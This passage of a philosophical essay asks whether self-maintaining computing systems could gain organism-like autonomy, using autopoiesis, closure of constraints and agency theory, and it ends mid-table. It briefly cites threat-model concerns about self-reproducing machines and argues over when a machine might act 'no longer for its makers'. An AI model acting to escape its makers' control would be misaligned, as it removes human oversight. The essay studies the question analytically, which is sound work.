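# Whether a self-sustaining, increasingly complex computing system could become autonomous

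## The argument and the two meanings of autonomy

Autonomy means self-government. The ancient Greeks applied the word to city-states, and modern philosophers extended it to persons (Moreno, Etxeberria and Umerez, 2008, *The autonomy of biological individuals and artificial models*). Engineers now apply it to machines that run without an operator. Some biologists and philosophers apply it to living things, because an organism produces and maintains itself and acts to stay in existence. Researchers in artificial life, who study lifelike systems made of software, hardware or chemicals, have long asked whether a machine could be autonomous in this biological sense. One argument is that a computing system whose processes sustained themselves and built on their own results would eventually become autonomous in the way an organism is.

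Two cases show different ways a system can work on its own. In late 2026 the AI company Anthropic used 1,000 software agents running on its model Claude Fable 5.2 to convert an existing proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that the job took 30 hours, and Punto Informatico's *Claude Fable 5.2 progetta un sistema operativo completo* reports that it needed minimal human intervention. In another run, an engineer asked the model for a prototype operating system, and more than 1,000 agents wrote, tested and revised code for eight days without a break.

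The other case is a bacterium in a pond, which nobody has given a task. It takes in nutrients and uses their energy to rebuild its own proteins and membrane. Moreno and colleagues give the example of ion pumps, which the cell makes itself. Water pressure would destroy the cell if the pumps didn't push ions across its membrane, against the direction in which they would drift. The software agents can stop and resume work a week later because their files stay on the disk, but if the bacterium's chemistry stops at ordinary temperatures, the bacterium soon breaks down and can't be restarted.

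The agents have a great deal of task autonomy, meaning they can carry out assigned work for long stretches without human help. The bacterium has organism-like autonomy, meaning its own activity produces and maintains what it needs to keep existing, and it acts by norms that arise from that need. A norm in this sense is a standard by which what a system does or undergoes counts as good or bad for that system. A torn membrane is bad for the bacterium whether or not anyone observes it, whereas a failed step in the proof is bad because Anthropic wanted a proof.

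Researchers in artificial life have made much the same distinction under other names. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007), in *Autonomy*, sort the field's many definitions into behavioural autonomy, which concerns how steadily and flexibly a system deals with its surroundings, and constitutive autonomy, which concerns whether the system makes itself a distinct entity. Task autonomy is a kind of behavioural autonomy, while organism-like autonomy is constitutive autonomy together with the norms that come with it. Both differ from the autonomy of an adult human. Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, a handbook chapter on the ethics of AI, expects a fully autonomous agent to form its own life-plan and revise it in light of experience. Bacteria do not do this, and the argument about self-sustaining machines does not require it.

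### Some basic terms

A language model is a probability distribution over sequences of text. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and a program generates text by drawing one token at a time. Large language models (LLMs) have billions of adjustable numbers and are trained on enormous collections of text. Nisioti, Glanois and colleagues (2024), in *From Text to Life*, point out that such a model does nothing between calls.

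An LLM agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The software, which *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) calls scaffolding, sends the model a description of the situation and carries out whatever action the model's output specifies, such as running a program or searching the web. It then adds the result to the text and calls the model again. If the agent uses files as memory, the loop can go on for days.

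Feedback occurs when the effects of a system's actions change what it does next. A thermostat turns the heating off once the room is warm. Wheeler mentions the Watt governor, which controls the speed of a steam engine in a similar way.

In self-organization, parts that follow only local rules produce order in the whole without central control. Wheeler's example is Craig Reynolds's computer simulation of flocking, in which each virtual bird keeps a moderate distance from its neighbours and roughly matches their speed. These rules are enough for a flock to form and stay together as it steers around obstacles.

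An open system depends on a flow of energy and matter. Candle flames, hurricanes and organisms are all open systems, but *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) adds that organisms also build the structures that channel the flow. A running computer is open to at least the flow of energy, since it draws current and sheds heat, so a flow of energy alone does not distinguish an organism from a computer.

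### The argument in four premises

Writers put the argument in various ways, some of them as a warning, like Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, who fears energy-seeking, self-reproducing machines of no great intelligence. Its general form has four premises:

1. An organism's autonomy consists in the way its processes sustain one another.
2. A computing system could have processes organized in that way.
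3. Such processes can build on their own results and grow more complex.
4. Past some point the system would act for itself and no longer for its makers.

If premises 1 and 2 are true, the machine keeps itself going. The other two premises are meant to show that such a machine also acts on its own account.

Premise 1 is true only if a bacterium is autonomous because of how its processes depend on one another, with its carbon chemistry and billions of years of descent being incidental. This idea goes back to the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, whose theory of autopoiesis (self-production) describes a cell as a network of processes that makes the components and boundary that keep the network running. In 1979 Varela proposed a wider class of autonomous systems. As Froese and colleagues explain, he still required the processes to depend on one another and together form a distinct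 unit, but dropped the implication that they must physically synthesize anything. Machines become candidates for autonomy only under this wider definition, so someone who rejects it can accept premise 1 about cells without drawing any conclusion about computers.

Premise 1 also needs to be narrower, because a candle flame fits its wording. The flame's heat melts and vaporizes the wax that fuels it, and the flame recovers from a small puff of air. But Moreno and colleagues deny that a flame is autonomous, because it merely reacts to disturbances and cannot select among actions. An adequate version of the premise has to say what kind of mutual support a cell has and a flame lacks. The leading proposal is closure of constraints, an arrangement in which the structures that channel a system's processes depend on one another for their maintenance.

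Premise 2 depends heavily on what counts as the computing system. If it is the software alone, partial examples exist. *Dalek* (2026) describes software machines that rebuild a deleted record from a stored specification, replace faulty members and restart a neighbour that someone has terminated. But each repair works towards a target fixed in advance, and the machines still need hardware to run on. If the system includes the hardware, premise 2 requires a machine that maintains its own chips, power supply and cooling. Nisioti and colleagues note that researchers often consider this kind of self-sustainability out of reach for digital agents.

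It would be unfair to demand complete independence, since no organism has it. Hintze (2026) makes this point in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, in defending the idea that language models could be alive. Humans need amino acids that their bodies cannot make, and a virus needs a host that supplies its whole metabolism. This is a good reply to anyone who wants a machine to build itself from nothing, but a bacterium still differs from a server in who does the maintenance. The bacterium gets materials from its pond and maintains itself, while technicians both supply the server's materials and maintain it. Premise 2 needs a machine that maintains itself as the bacterium does.

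Premise 3 requires growth in the organization that sustains the system. The agents made a complicated operating system in eight days, but making it left them no better able to keep themselves running. Froese and colleagues report a suggestion by Xabier Barandiaran and Alvaro Moreno that is closer to the kind of growth required. On this view, self-organization requires a system to generate at least one large-scale constraint on its parts, whereas autonomy involves an open process in which the number of self-generated constraints increases. A self-sustaining system won't necessarily do this. A whirlpool, for example, settles into its pattern and stays there. Moreno and colleagues think that functional complexity comes only from many rounds of self-organization over time, and that in evolution it has depended more on new layers of regulation than on a larger number of parts. Premise 3 therefore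 needs some mechanism by which a system keeps the results of one round and uses them in the next.

Premise 4 refers to a point past which things change, but theorists disagree about whether such a point could exist. Varela held that a system is either autopoietic or not. The philosopher Mark Bickhard treats autonomy as graded, because systems can contribute to their own persistence in different ways and to different degrees. On his view, a machine might gradually approach organism-like autonomy without ever crossing a threshold.

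A self-sustaining system also has to act for itself, which takes more than staying in existence. On a common account, it must be a distinct individual, be the source of its own activity and have its own norms. *A Matter of Time* (2026) allows that a system can be autonomous without a rich form of agency. It traces norms to precariousness, the condition of a system whose parts decay and whose organization ends if its activity stops. Some courses of events preserve that organization and others lead to its breakdown, so the system can succeed or fail before anyone assigns it a goal.

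Premise 4 makes a further claim in its last words, "no longer for its makers". This claim needs its own argument, because a system can act for itself and remain useful to somebody else. Yeast in a brewery feeds, repairs and reproduces itself by its own norms while making beer for the brewer. An argument from Moreno and colleagues gives the premise some support. They say that a strictly designed system can hardly be autonomous, because either its actions leave its identity as the designer made it, or they reshape that identity and the system stops being the designer's product. If they are right, anyone who built a machine with organism-like autonomy would have given up some control over what it was, but it would not follow that the machine's interests would diverge from the builder's.

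### Why machines can seem to have a lot of autonomy or almost none

Some researchers, however, claim that present machines have almost no autonomy. *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* concludes that any agency machines appear to show is that of the people who created them, and that machines are unlikely to develop even a minimal agency of their own. Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLife*, are far more hopeful about artificial life, but they describe today's coding agents as "sophisticated automation, not autonomy", because such agents pursue tasks that humans define and evaluate.

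The claim is false as a statement about task autonomy, and it has become less accurate over the past year. Fortune (2026) reported in January that a swarm of agents had worked on a web browser for a week without human intervention. The chief executive of Cursor, the company behind the project, said the result "kind of works". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October the share of research tasks its agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work of four to eight hours. OpenAI says humans remain central to the research, but "almost no autonomy" is a poor description of agents with these completion rates.

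The claim is much easier to defend as a statement about organism-like autonomy. The agents in these examples did not make or maintain the computers they ran on, and someone else decided what would count as success. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds the same dependence in both simpler and more elaborate machines. A controller tracks a setpoint it did not choose. A program that learns from rewards evaluates its own behaviour, but its reward function comes from outside. A language model imitates patterns in human writing.

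Froese and colleagues pointed out in 2007 that the two meanings produce this apparent conflict. The gap between machines and organisms looks like a matter of degree under the behavioural meaning but absolute under the constitutive one. They object that behavioural definitions can be so loose that a thermostat counts as autonomous, while constitutive definitions exclude nearly everything anyone has built. They propose treating the two as separate dimensions, so that a system can score high on one and low on the other. A longer unaided run is therefore not direct evidence of organism-like autonomy. It could matter indirectly, since a system able to do a week's engineering might one day do the engineering needed for its own upkeep.

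The size of the remaining gap depends partly on one's philosophy. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) describes the range of views. Those who tie autonomy to metabolism tend to hold that current artificial systems cannot have it, whereas functionalists, who define a property by what it does rather than what it is made of, can accept a machine as autonomous if it regulates itself and keeps itself viable.

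### Seven test cases

Definitions of autonomy are easiest to judge by what they let in and what they keep out. Seven cases cover most of the ground.

| Case | What keeps it going | What makes it a useful test |
|---|---|---|
| Candle flame | Its own heat, with a supply of wax and air | It sustains itself but does not select among actions |
| Thermostat | People who build, power and repair it | It uses feedback to reach a target that someone else set |
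| Virus | The metabolism of a host cell | It reproduces and evolves but is inert outside a cell |
| Bacterium | Its own metabolism, with nutrients from outside | It is the standard example of organism-like autonomy |
| Computer virus | Computers that other people run | It copies itself and maintains nothing |
| LLM agent | A company's computers and a user's instructions | It combines high task autonomy with little part in its own upkeep |
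| Data centre with its staff | Technicians, spare parts, electricity and automatic software | Most of the work of upkeep happens inside it, and people do much of that work |

Hossaini counts bacteria as alive but not viruses, because only bacteria process energy for themselves. Hintze counts viruses as alive because they evolve by natural selection. A definition of organism-like autonomy has to use Hossaini's criterion of energy and upkeep, since a thing can evolve without sustaining itself. Computer viruses meet both criteria less well than biological viruses do. They copy themselves, but Hossaini writes that, as far as anyone knows, they do not mutate spontaneously.

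The data centre is the hardest case to judge. Since the early 2000s, computer engineers have worked on systems that configure, repair and protect themselves without human input. EBSCO's *Self-management (computer science)* describes this effort as modelled on the human autonomic nervous system. Such software can move work away from a failed disk, but a technician still has to replace the disk. If the technicians count as part of the system, it comes fairly close to maintaining itself, since it orders parts, pays for power and trains new staff, but much of its autonomy then belongs to the people in it. If they are outsiders, the system is a very large machine that people maintain. The answer to premise 2 can change with that choice alone, so anyone who calls a computing system self-sustaining first has to say what the system includes.

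## What it means for a system to sustain itself

Rocks and computers persist without maintaining themselves. A granite boulder can last for millions of years because strong bonds hold its minerals together, and if someone splits it, each half is still granite. *Biological organisation as closure of constraints* (Montévil and Mossio, 2015) groups computers with rocks in this respect, since taking a computer apart does not make its components disintegrate.

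A thermostat uses feedback to keep a room's temperature steady, but this doesn't maintain the thermostat's own parts. If its sensor breaks, warming the room won't repair it. People often mistake feedback for self-maintenance because both are circular. *Genealogies of organizational closure* (Rubin, Roli and colleagues, 2026) traces the confusion to cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control in animals and machines. The founders of cybernetics took the idea of feedback from an analysis of the centrifugal governor and came to equate it with circular causation in general.

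A candle flame renews some of the conditions it needs to exist. As *The Whole Person. Towards a Naturalism of Minds and Persons* explains in presenting Mark Bickhard's views, a flame lasts only while it stays above the temperature needed for burning. Its heat vaporizes wax and sets up air currents that bring in oxygen and carry off waste, and the fresh fuel and oxygen keep the flame hot. When this activity stops, the flame no longer exists, whereas a thermostat with a flat battery is still a thermostat. But the flame's contribution is narrow. A candle maker supplied the wick, which shapes the burning by drawing up melted wax, and the flame only burns the wick away.

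A living cell makes its own equivalent of the wick. It builds the structures that channel its chemistry, and that chemistry supplies what it needs to build them.

### Autopoiesis

Maturana and Varela defined an autopoietic system in 1972 as a network of processes that produce components. These components must interact in ways that continually regenerate the network that produced them. They must also make the network a distinct unit in space, with a boundary it creates itself.

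A bacterium absorbs sugar. Its metabolism, the network of chemical reactions inside it, breaks the sugar down and uses the pieces and the energy to make proteins and fatty molecules called lipids. The lipids form a thin sheet, the membrane, which surrounds the cell, lets some molecules through and holds others in. Without the membrane, the enzymes and half-finished products would drift into the surrounding water and soon become too dilute to react with one another. Because the membrane keeps them concentrated, metabolism continues and makes more lipids, which replace those the membrane loses.

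A car factory is allopoietic, meaning that it produces something other than itself. It makes cars, but outside builders put up its walls.

Montévil and Mossio think a central weakness of the definition is that it doesn't specify what the closed loop consists of. A cell is open to a flow of matter and energy but closed in some other respect, and the definition doesn't make clear how the two are related. This makes it hard to say why the water cycle doesn't qualify, since seas produce clouds, clouds produce rain, rain produces rivers and rivers produce seas.

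Theorists have proposed many fixes. Rubin and colleagues list eight notions of closure, including Robert Rosen's closure to efficient causation. In *Closure, causal*, Mossio (2013) reports growing agreement that closure matters, but no agreement on a single definition. Closure of constraints is the most useful version for judging machines because we can test for it part by part.

### Constraints, dependence and closure

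Montévil and Mossio begin with a process in which some A becomes B, such as a reaction that turns sugar into something else. A thing C is a constraint on that process, at a timescale τ, if it meets two conditions:

1. At τ, A becomes B differently under the influence of C than it would without C.
2. At τ, the features of C that make this difference stay the same through the process.

An enzyme meets both conditions. It makes a reaction go much faster and comes out of it unchanged. But it is a constraint only over the time that the reaction takes, because the second condition fails over shorter or longer periods. The enzyme changes briefly during the reaction, when it binds to the molecule it works on, and it eventually decays.

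Blood vessels constrain the flow of oxygen in the same way. They carry it close to every cell, whereas without them it would only diffuse. The body remodels its vessels, but far more slowly than blood moves through them.

By this definition, a constraint gives no energy or matter to the process it channels. Montévil and Mossio argue that this holds even for the heart, which pushes the blood. They say the energy comes from chemical stores in the heart's muscle cells, and each beat depletes those stores. The constraint is the heart's architecture, which turns that energy into movement and is still there after the beat.

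One constraint depends on another when the second channels a process that produces the features the first needs to work. Ribosomes, the cell's protein-building machines, assemble an enzyme by following a strand of messenger RNA, a working copy of a gene. Assembly doesn't use up the ribosomes or the strand, so both are constraints on it, and the enzyme depends on both. The dependence is direct if no later process contributes to the feature. In animal cells, for example, other proteins help a new enzyme take its final shape, which means the final shape depends directly on them and only indirectly on the messenger RNA.

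A set of constraints then has closure if three things are true:

1. Each constraint in the set depends directly on at least one other.
2. Each constraint contributes, directly or indirectly, to producing at least one other.
3. The set does not divide into two separate closed sets.

The water cycle does not count as self-sustaining because its stages do not constrain one another. A constraint channels a process and remains unchanged by it, but rain turns into the river. The ground and the sun's heat channel the water, but the cycle does not produce them.

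A flame fails for a different reason. Its pattern of air currents might count as a constraint on the supply of oxygen, but closure requires at least two constraints that renew each other, and the flame doesn't produce a second. Mossio and Bich (2017) argue in *What makes biological organisation teleological?* that a circular process determines itself only if it constrains itself. Mossio, Bich and Moreno (2013) go further and treat closure of constraints as the crucial difference between organisms and other natural systems. Montévil and Mossio are more careful, leaving open whether some complex chemical systems might have closure and adding that a system with closure need not be an organism.

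### The same diagram for a cell and a data centre

Four parts of a bacterium are enough to show a closed loop. A real cell has thousands, and this sketch leaves out the genes.

| Constraint | What it channels | What renews it |
|---|---|---|
| Ribosomes | The joining of amino acids into proteins | RNA polymerase makes the RNA in them, and the membrane keeps their ingredients together |
| RNA polymerase | The copying of genes into RNA | Ribosomes build it |
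| Lipid-making enzyme | The reactions that produce lipids | Ribosomes build it |
| Membrane | The movement of molecules in and out | The lipid-making enzyme supplies its lipids |

If an arrow means "helps to make or repair", the table gives two loops that share the ribosomes:

```
ribosomes → lipid-making enzyme → membrane → ribosomes
ribosomes → RNA polymerase → ribosomes
```

Suppose a poison permanently stops the ribosomes. The enzymes already in the cell keep working for a while, but they decay and nothing replaces them. The membrane then gets no new lipids and starts to leak. The ingredients for new ribosomes escape, so damage to one part eventually destroys all four.

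Montévil and Mossio point out that the parts of such a loop must work at different speeds. A constraint may depend on something that works more slowly than it does, but this can't be true at every step, because the last step leads back to the start. Somewhere a slow constraint must depend on a faster one. In their example, an enzyme helps bone to harden. Cells make the enzyme faster than the bone hardens, so they have to keep making it throughout.

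Here is the same table for a data centre.

| Constraint | What it channels | What renews it without staff | What renews it with staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Electric current, into computation | Nothing | Technicians install replacements made elsewhere |
| Cooling plant | Heat, out of the building | Nothing | Technicians repair pumps and fans |
| Power equipment | Electricity, to the servers | Nothing | Technicians replace batteries and switches |
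| Control software | Work, to healthy servers | The chips reload it from stored copies | The chips reload it, and engineers correct it |

```
Without staff:  chips → control software
With staff:     chips → (income → wages → food) → technicians → chips
```

Without staff, the computing system can't sustain itself because its control software can't replace machines that fail. The software can keep the system running longer by moving work off a failing server or turning up the cooling, but the machines still wear out, and each failure uses up a spare.

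When a computing system has staff, the loop that sustains it includes people. Technicians repair the machines, and revenue from the machines pays the technicians. Because the replacement chips come from a factory, the loop also includes the factory's workers and suppliers.

Montévil and Mossio would probably not count this as closure. They suggest that a human group in which some members hunt and others cook depends on hunting only indirectly, because the food still has to be cooked. Wages contribute even less directly to maintaining a technician's body. The machines also need the technicians to form a closed system, whereas a technician's cells form one without the data centre.

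This verdict is less secure than it looks, however. Whether a dependence is direct can vary with how finely one divides the steps, and Montévil and Mossio say they offer no theoretical justification for giving direct dependence such a central role. The imbalance between technicians and machines is a stronger reason to deny that the machines maintain themselves.

### Kauffman's work cycle

The tables show which parts renew which, but building a ribosome also takes energy. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman connected this energy to the constraints through his definition of work, which Mossio gives as the "constrained release of energy into relatively few degrees of freedom". A degree of freedom is an independent way in which something can move or change. Petrol burning in an open dish sends hot gas in every direction, but in an engine the cylinder blocks every direction except one, so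 the gas pushes the piston.

Kauffman's work cycle requires a system to use some of its work to rebuild at least some of the constraints that made the work possible. The engine uses none of its work to make cylinders. A factory made its cylinder, and running the engine wears the cylinder out.

In a cell, breaking down sugar releases energy. Enzymes control the breakdown so that part of the energy goes into making ATP, a molecule that carries energy around the cell, and the rest escapes as heat. The cell uses ATP to build proteins, which would not assemble without energy. Some of those proteins are the enzymes that control the breakdown of sugar. Because some energy escapes as heat in every cycle, the cell has to keep taking in food.

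A data centre uses a great deal of energy under very precise constraints, with its chips directing current through billions of tiny switches. Nearly all the energy ends up as heat, and none of it rebuilds a chip. Kauffman's condition is fairly weak, though, because a system can meet it by rebuilding only some of its constraints. A robot that used the building's electricity to cut its own replacement gears would complete a small work cycle, but it would be far from closure because it would still depend on people for its motors, its sensors and everything else.

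### Precariousness

Parts can support one another without being active, as the stones of an arch do, and the stones survive if the arch falls. A cell's parts wouldn't survive for long without the cell, and many theorists think this dependence is essential to autonomy. *A Matter of Time*, as the previous section explained, traces norms to it. Enactivism, a school of cognitive science that grew out of Maturana and Varela's work, includes it in its definition of autonomy. In the version that *The Enactive Approach to Habits* quotes, an autonomous system consists of processes that actively sustain an identity "under precarious circumstances".

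*Pregnant Agencies* observes that every system far from equilibrium, including flames and storms, tends to decay, but holds that only living systems actively work against this decay.

Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, divide precariousness into systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility. A breakdown can occur in the system as a whole, in the processes that make it up, or in the energetic conditions those processes rely on, respectively. They illustrate all three with a glider in the Game of Life, a grid of squares, each on or off, in which a square's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. A glider is a pattern of five "on" squares that reappears one square further along the diagonal every four steps.

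Only the pattern itself keeps the glider together, and a collision can break it up. McShaffrey, Agmon and Beer (2026), in *Matters of life and death in computational cell biology*, describe how to work out exactly which surroundings it survives. They treat the glider as its "on" squares plus a boundary layer of "off" squares around them. They sort every combination of glider and immediate surroundings by whether the next step preserves the glider or destroys it. The limits of its survival follow from its own processes, and McShaffrey and colleagues call such limits intrinsic.

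In most computer models of cells, the limits are extrinsic. The modeller decides, for instance, that a cell dies when its oxygen falls below a certain level. A programmer who deletes a software agent when its score reaches zero is also imposing an extrinsic limit.

Beer and Di Paolo mainly argue that each kind of fragility depends on what is hardwired into the system's definition. Hardwired parts can't break and need no upkeep, but anything that emerges from the system's activity can fall apart. In the Game of Life, the grid and the rules are hardwired, and the glider is emergent. Similarly, describing an AI agent as a pattern of running programs hardwires the computer, so the agent can seem to maintain itself very well. A description that includes the chips and the cooling plant shows that most of what the agent needs is decaying and that the agent does nothing about it.

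Dormant organisms complicate the idea that an organism ends when its activity stops, since a bacterial spore would then be dead. McShaffrey and colleagues note that organisms with almost no metabolic activity can revive, and they cite a suggestion that dormant yeast dies when it loses the ability to express its genes. Survival therefore seems to depend on whether the loop can start again. A computer also survives being switched off, so the contrast between organisms and computers is less sharp than discussions of precariousness suggest. They still differ after restarting, because a revived spore resumes rebuilding its own parts, whereas a computer doesn't rebuild its parts as they wear out.

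### The objection from dependence

As Hintze pointed out, no organism is completely independent. Even plants need sunlight, and animals need food. If a cell counts as self-sustaining despite such needs, it may seem arbitrary to refuse the same description to a data centre because it needs technicians.

The usual reply is that closure concerns constraints, not matter or energy. A bacterium imports sugar but makes the enzymes that process it. This accounts for the examples of food and sunlight, but it is incomplete because organisms also rely on constraints they do not make, such as the rock a limpet clings to.

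Montévil and Mossio allow for this. Their diagram has five constraints, C1 to C5, of which C2, C3 and C4 form a closed group whose members renew one another. C5 helps to produce a member of the group, but nothing in the diagram produces C5. C1 depends on the group but doesn't help to produce any of its members. The system consists only of C2, C3 and C4, while C1 and C5 belong to its surroundings. The reply should therefore be that an organism has its own closed set of constraints, whatever else it relies on, whereas the machinery of a data centre without staff contains no such set.

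This rule classifies parasites fairly well. A tapeworm has no gut and absorbs food that its host has digested, but it builds its own membranes, enzymes and ribosomes, so it has closure. A virus has no ribosomes, so it relies on its host's ribosomes to build its proteins. It does nothing to maintain those ribosomes, so it is in the same position as C1.

Domesticated crops pass as well. Maize can hardly spread its own seed, because the kernels stay on the cob inside the husk, and it would soon die out without farmers. But each maize plant grows its own leaves and roots and replaces its own enzymes. Closure concerns how an individual keeps itself going and does not require it to reproduce. So heavy dependence on people does not in itself disqualify a machine. The data centre depends on technicians for its working parts, which maize makes for itself even when a farmer waters and protects it.

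Gut bacteria are a harder case because they break down fibre and make some vitamins for their host, which feeds and shelters them. The host's dependence is probably indirect in most cases, since many chemical reactions separate a bacterial vitamin from any structure in the human body. But in some partnerships, each species depends directly on the other. Montévil and Mossio hold that only the largest closed system has closure, so two organisms that directly maintain each other would form one such system, and neither would have closure on its own. Since organisms so often live in partnerships, the criterion could exclude many of the individuals it was meant to describe.

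Their solution is to measure a "tendency to closure". They imagine a small volume inside one organism, expand it steadily, and count how many dependencies between constraints each expansion adds. The count rises as the volume grows to include more of the organism, peaks at the organism's edge, drops sharply beyond it, and rises again at the next organism. They expect a biofilm, a mat of bacteria living together, to score lower than a single bacterium.

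The method recovers the individuals, but Montévil and Mossio call their treatment preliminary and try it only on an imaginary pair of cells. An investigator also has to know roughly where the organisms are before starting. Finally, the method makes closure a matter of degree rather than yes or no, so it is harder to find the point in premise 4 at which a machine would begin to act for itself.

Other critics think the theory is too permissive. Justin Garson imagines a gas leak in a laboratory that persists because the gas knocks out every scientist who comes to seal it. The leak contributes to its own persistence, but it doesn't have biological functions. *Closure of Constraints as a Theoretical Model* (Rider, 2024) answers such objections by treating closure as a deliberately general model and its generality as a strength. The definition can also exclude this case directly. The hole in the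 pipe constrains the flow of gas, but the escaping gas doesn't constrain anything, so there is no second constraint to complete a loop.

Software is a harder case. Suppose two monitoring programs run on one server, and each restarts the other if it crashes. Each is a constraint on the process that restores its partner, and together they seem to meet all three conditions for closure. The hardware is then an outside constraint like C5, and Montévil and Mossio set no limit on how much of the work outside constraints may do. One possible reply is that the programs are not precarious, since a copy of each stays on the disk whether or not its partner runs. Another is that a self-sustaining system must renew the structures that do most of the work, which here are the chips. The second reply fits the bacterium and the tapeworm and excludes the two programs, but it requires a measure of how much work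 each constraint does, which the definition of closure does not supply.

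## What an agent needs beyond staying in existence

A system could rebuild all its own parts and still do nothing about its surroundings. Self-maintenance is therefore not enough to support premise 4, which is that a self-sustaining machine would come to act for itself. Whether it would depends on what acting requires, and definitions of agency range from one that includes earthquakes to one that excludes every animal except humans.

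### Three conditions for agency

In 2009 Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency*, started from a description they hoped nobody would dispute: an agent is a system that does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in some environment. They drew three conditions from it:

- **Individuality:** the system marks itself off from its surroundings.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system is the active source of what passes between it and its surroundings.
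- **Normativity:** the system regulates this activity by norms of its own.

They require an agent to be an individual because an observer can group objects in any way that is useful. Someone may call a pen, some paper, a lamp and a computer a "workplace", but nothing in those objects joins them. If a system were an individual only because an observer treated it as one, the observer would need a second observer to be an individual, and so on without end. A cell avoids this regress because its own activity produces the membrane that separates it from the water around it.

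A gas in a bottle lacks individuality because the bottle sets its boundaries. It also fails the other two conditions, as anything without individuality must, because there is no individual to act or have norms. A robot is a more useful example. Bolts hold it together and its designer thinks of it as one thing, but neither fact results from anything the robot does.

Asymmetry is harder to define. A system and its surroundings always affect each other, so acting must involve more than exchanging matter and energy. The agent is not always the side that supplies the energy. A gliding bird steers with slight movements of its wings while the wind does nearly all the work. Looking for the side whose changes come first and predict the other's does not always identify the agent either. A person diving into the sea is acting and a person falling off a cliff is not, although they move in almost the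 same way after the first split second.

Barandiaran and colleagues therefore settle for a weaker idea, which they call modulation. An agent sometimes changes the conditions under which it and its surroundings affect each other:

```
dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)
dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)
Δp    = H_T(S),   where p is part of Q
```

S is the state of the agent, E is the state of its environment, and Q is the set of conditions that shape how they interact. The first two equations are symmetrical because the changes in S and E each depend on both states. In the third, which holds only for a period T, the agent's own state changes one of the conditions, p. For example, a diver's muscles end the contact with the ground, and gravity then produces the rest of the movement.

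A kitten whose mother pulls it closer to keep it warm fails only this requirement. The kitten is an individual, and warmth is good for it by its own norms, but the mother does the acting. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that their definition is incomplete, because a modeller can often choose whether to describe something as a condition or as an ordinary variable.

The tremors of Parkinson's disease meet every condition except normativity. The person is an individual and the source of the movement, but the tremor doesn't serve any norm of theirs. Norms make failure possible. A bacterium swimming in search of sugar can fail to find any, which matters to its survival, whereas a planet can't fail to obey the law of gravity. The swimming bacterium meets all three conditions.

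A list of conditions doesn't explain what kind of system would meet them, so Barandiaran and colleagues also describe one. In simplified form, a system is an agent if:

1. It is a network of processes in which each depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down in isolation.
2. It depends on certain conditions in its surroundings.
3. It changes how it interacts with those surroundings in ways that help keep some of its processes going.

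This description doesn't mention metabolism or carbon. It is also easier to satisfy than closure of constraints, because it concerns processes and not the structures that channel them. A candle flame arguably meets the first two parts, since the burning and the flow of fuel and air sustain each other. Only the third part clearly excludes the flame, which cannot change how it draws on wax and air when it is about to go out.

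The regulation must also come from the system as a whole. A built-in controller that follows a fixed norm, whatever state the rest of the system is in, counts as an outside constraint. This counts against a machine with a separate safety module, but it also makes animal reflexes hard to classify, because a reflex helps the animal while working more or less independently of the rest of its body. Barandiaran and colleagues leave the status of reflexes open.

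*I Act Therefore I Live?* (Tomczyk, 2024) reports an objection about boundaries from Fred Cummins, who suggests treating the cat and kitten as one system. The source of the kitten's movement is then inside the system, and the family seems to meet all three conditions. If it does, the observer is choosing what counts as the individual after all. The wording of the first part does not rule out the family, because every process in either body depends on and supports others. Montévil and Mossio's rule that a closed set must not divide into two separate closed sets would probably exclude it, since the cat and the kitten each have closure of their own.

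### Noticing trouble in time

Two cells might both rebuild their membranes and enzymes. One does so at a fixed rate until the sugar around it runs out, and then dies. The other detects that sugar is becoming scarce and swims elsewhere. Both are autopoietic while they live, so autopoiesis can't distinguish them.

Di Paolo introduced adaptivity to capture the difference. An adaptive system detects a drift towards breakdown and corrects it before it is too late. Tomczyk explains that Di Paolo regards autopoiesis as all-or-nothing but adaptivity as a matter of degree, and holds that only a system with both is an agent.

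Di Paolo divides an adaptive act into four phases. The system senses a negative tendency, a corrective mechanism starts, the tendency reverses, and the mechanism switches off. A bacterium does this by sensing only whether the concentration of a chemical is rising or falling, then changing how often its flagella, the filaments that propel it, reverse their rotation. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that it has no access to its own position in space. The bacterium does need some time between the first sign of trouble and collapse, because a system that broke down immediately could not correct anything.

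The argument about machines leaves out adaptivity. A machine could replace all its parts on a fixed schedule, and even grow more complex, without detecting that something was going wrong. It would satisfy premises 2 and 3 without acting for itself. Adding a fault detector would be easy, since engineers already fit them to disks and engines, but the detector would also have to protect something that the machine itself keeps going, whereas a disk monitor protects a disk that people made and will replace.

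Alvaro Moreno adds that an agent must change its surroundings, or its relation to them, to its own benefit. He and Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo define a minimal agent as a chemical system that actively constrains its boundary conditions to maintain itself. Their simplest example is the ion pumps described earlier. A cell that slows its metabolism in response to a shortage is adaptive, but by this definition it is not acting as an agent, because it has adjusted only itself.

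Moreno and Etxeberria (2005), in *Agency in Natural and Artificial Systems*, argue that in the simplest organisms, self-construction and action are two aspects of one organization. The metabolism that builds a bacterium also drives its swimming. In a robot the two are separate, since a factory builds the body and the robot's activity contributes nothing to building it. Moreno, in *On Minimal Autonomous Agency*, concludes that anyone who wants to make an artificial agent must eventually study how living things produced agents, even if building simple systems seems more direct.

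### Four conditions that do not form a ladder

In *A Matter of Time*, published in June 2026, Amahury López-Díaz and Carlos Gershenson object that accounts based on adaptive self-stabilization, among which they include *Defining Agency*, are too permissive because flames and thermostats can be stable too. The objection is only partly fair, since Barandiaran and colleagues require the norms to be the system's own, but the candle flame does show this weakness in their first condition. López-Díaz and Gershenson separate four conditions that other writers often conflate.

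| Condition | What it requires | What falls short of it |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | The system rebuilds the constraints it needs while matter and energy pass through it | A whirlpool, which is orderly but rebuilds no constraints |
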